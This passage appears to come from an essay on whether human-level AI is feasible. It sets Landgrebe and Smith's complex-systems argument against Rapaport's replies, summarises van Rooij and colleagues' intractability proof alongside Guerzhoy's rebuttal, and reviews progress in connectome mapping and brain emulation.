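The appeal to Feynman and Heisenberg is weak for a similar reason. Before Newton, the best thinkers could have said the same about the mathematics of motion. AI systems are also now proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so what people can discover unaided has become a poorer guide to what will ever be discovered.

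Rapaport's more important objection is that a machine may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. But people don't make exact predictions. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that the cars need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

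He also argues that a model has to leave things out to be useful. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who points out that a hot-air balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing and would only be distracted by the extra information. Animals' senses likewise ignore most of what is around them. If people get by with a very incomplete picture of the world, a machine might too.

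The first premise of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, that engineers must emulate the human nervous system, is also doubtful. Rapaport points out that a machine could get the same results as a person by different steps. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." There is no standard human brain to copy, either. People's abilities vary, and a machine would only have to come within the human range.

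Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AI too, because any AI would still have to cope with a world full of complex systems. Rapaport compares them to someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. His comparison shows that ruling out some methods doesn't prove a goal impossible, though it doesn't show that anyone has a method that works.

### Building without a theory

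The developers of a language model let training set the connection strengths instead of starting with a theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, although an implicit one that nobody wrote down. They are right, but this means that people can model something without first understanding it. The important question is how good such a model can be.

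Their book, in a passage Rapaport quotes, calls it impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for training a network to reply appropriately throughout any conversation. The book appeared in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Language models can now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make some mistakes that a person wouldn't, and Rapaport himself denied in 2023 that ChatGPT understood anything. Even so, collecting the data proved much less of an obstacle than the book claimed.

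In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models of a complex system, and give mostly correct syntax as an example of what such models can capture. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 must have captured much more than syntax. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human thought rests on practical intelligence, which works unconsciously, and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. Riding a bicycle might be an example, since few riders can explain how they balance. But a robot can learn the skill without a written description, by trying, falling over and adjusting, much as a child does.

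Landgrebe and Smith extend their conclusion to living things. They write that people can't engineer "other non-machine kinds of complex systems" to produce new kinds of intelligence. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they reason that engineering life would require modelling all of an organism's essential parts well enough to re-create them, and that those parts are complex systems too. If this were right, it would count against the example of a grown brain, which makes the reply from shared matter so secure.

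But people can grow things that they can't model. Researchers who grow organoids have no equations that predict what each cell will do, and the builders of the 2016 bacterial genome didn't know what all its genes did. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody could design a brain from equations, but growing one wouldn't require those equations.

### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

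*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a kind of computation but concludes that nobody can feasibly reproduce it by machine learning. The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as time allows of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

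Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. *n* is the length of the situation's description, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program must succeed slightly more often. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

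Van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this task is intractable, which means that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. Intractable problems soon become impractical to solve as *n* grows. For example, if a method needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, a computer that takes a billion steps a second will need about 40 trillion years when *n* is 100.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance.

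1. Someone receives examples of inputs, each with a yes-or-no output. Either a short, fast program predicts every output correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples.
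4. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program would exist. If it didn't, even after many attempts, there would almost certainly be none. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only seems human-like. They also argue that engineers can't get around this by building one ability at a time, because putting the pieces together would be intractable. But they accept that a computer could have human-like cognition in principle, so their conclusion, like Landgrebe and Smith's, is about feasibility.

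The flaw is in step 3. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia only had to learn human behaviour, whereas the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any process that a fast program could imitate. Some of those processes are unlearnable, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A method could learn these patterns and still fail on scrambled data.

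Guerzhoy shows that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, leaves the proof's mathematics unchanged. If the proof worked, it would therefore also show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

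Van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They call it a lower bound because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a very easy target, but they also made the task harder by requiring a method that works on examples unrelated to people.

It might be possible to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable, since people can follow complicated algorithms, including encryption methods, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written working, and that the task may become unnatural if they leave it out. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages that someone encrypted with a secret random key.

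A repaired proof would also have to account for a learning method's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. Convolutional networks, for example, are good at recognising images partly because they detect the same features in every part of a picture. Children must have helpful biases too, since they learn to talk from a limited number of examples. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone has found, or will find, the right biases for a machine with general intelligence. The theorem leaves open whether learning human behaviour is tractable, and nobody has proved that it is.

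### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have also tried to model whole brains, starting with small ones. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the goal of whole brain emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail, such as neurons or molecules. Landgrebe and Smith's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> particles therefore applies only to the most detailed version.

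Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a simulation that can control a real or virtual body.

| Animal | Neurons, roughly | Wiring mapped by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Nearly all, since 1986 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Several whole brains scanned, with proofreading under way |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,000 | Whole brain, since 2024 |
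| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Small samples |

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fly's brain, using its connectome, or wiring map, and predictions of which connections excite a neuron and which inhibit it. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding in real flies. It also reproduced part of the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

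This is impressive for a model that leaves out so much. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple electrical rule and fires only when something activates it. The model ignores the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical links between them, and slower chemical signals such as those that change with hunger, and it cannot learn. Its success is some evidence for Rapaport's view that an imperfect model can be good enough, at least for particular circuits.

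Most connectomes contain little information about molecules, which makes it hard to work out what each connection does. By October 2025, no method had captured every electrical pulse from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, so researchers can't fully check a whole-brain model against the activity of a real brain.

The roundworm shows how little a wiring map provides by itself. The worm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their wiring for about forty years, but models with simulated bodies still reproduce only specific behaviours. Landgrebe and Smith could take this as support. But researchers lack much of the data that a good model would need, so the slow progress doesn't show that the mathematics is at fault. A better test would be to collect complete molecular data and recordings from a worm and then try to model it. If that failed too, their case would be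 much stronger.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so nobody is close to emulating one. The language models of 2026 were developed without using connectomes.
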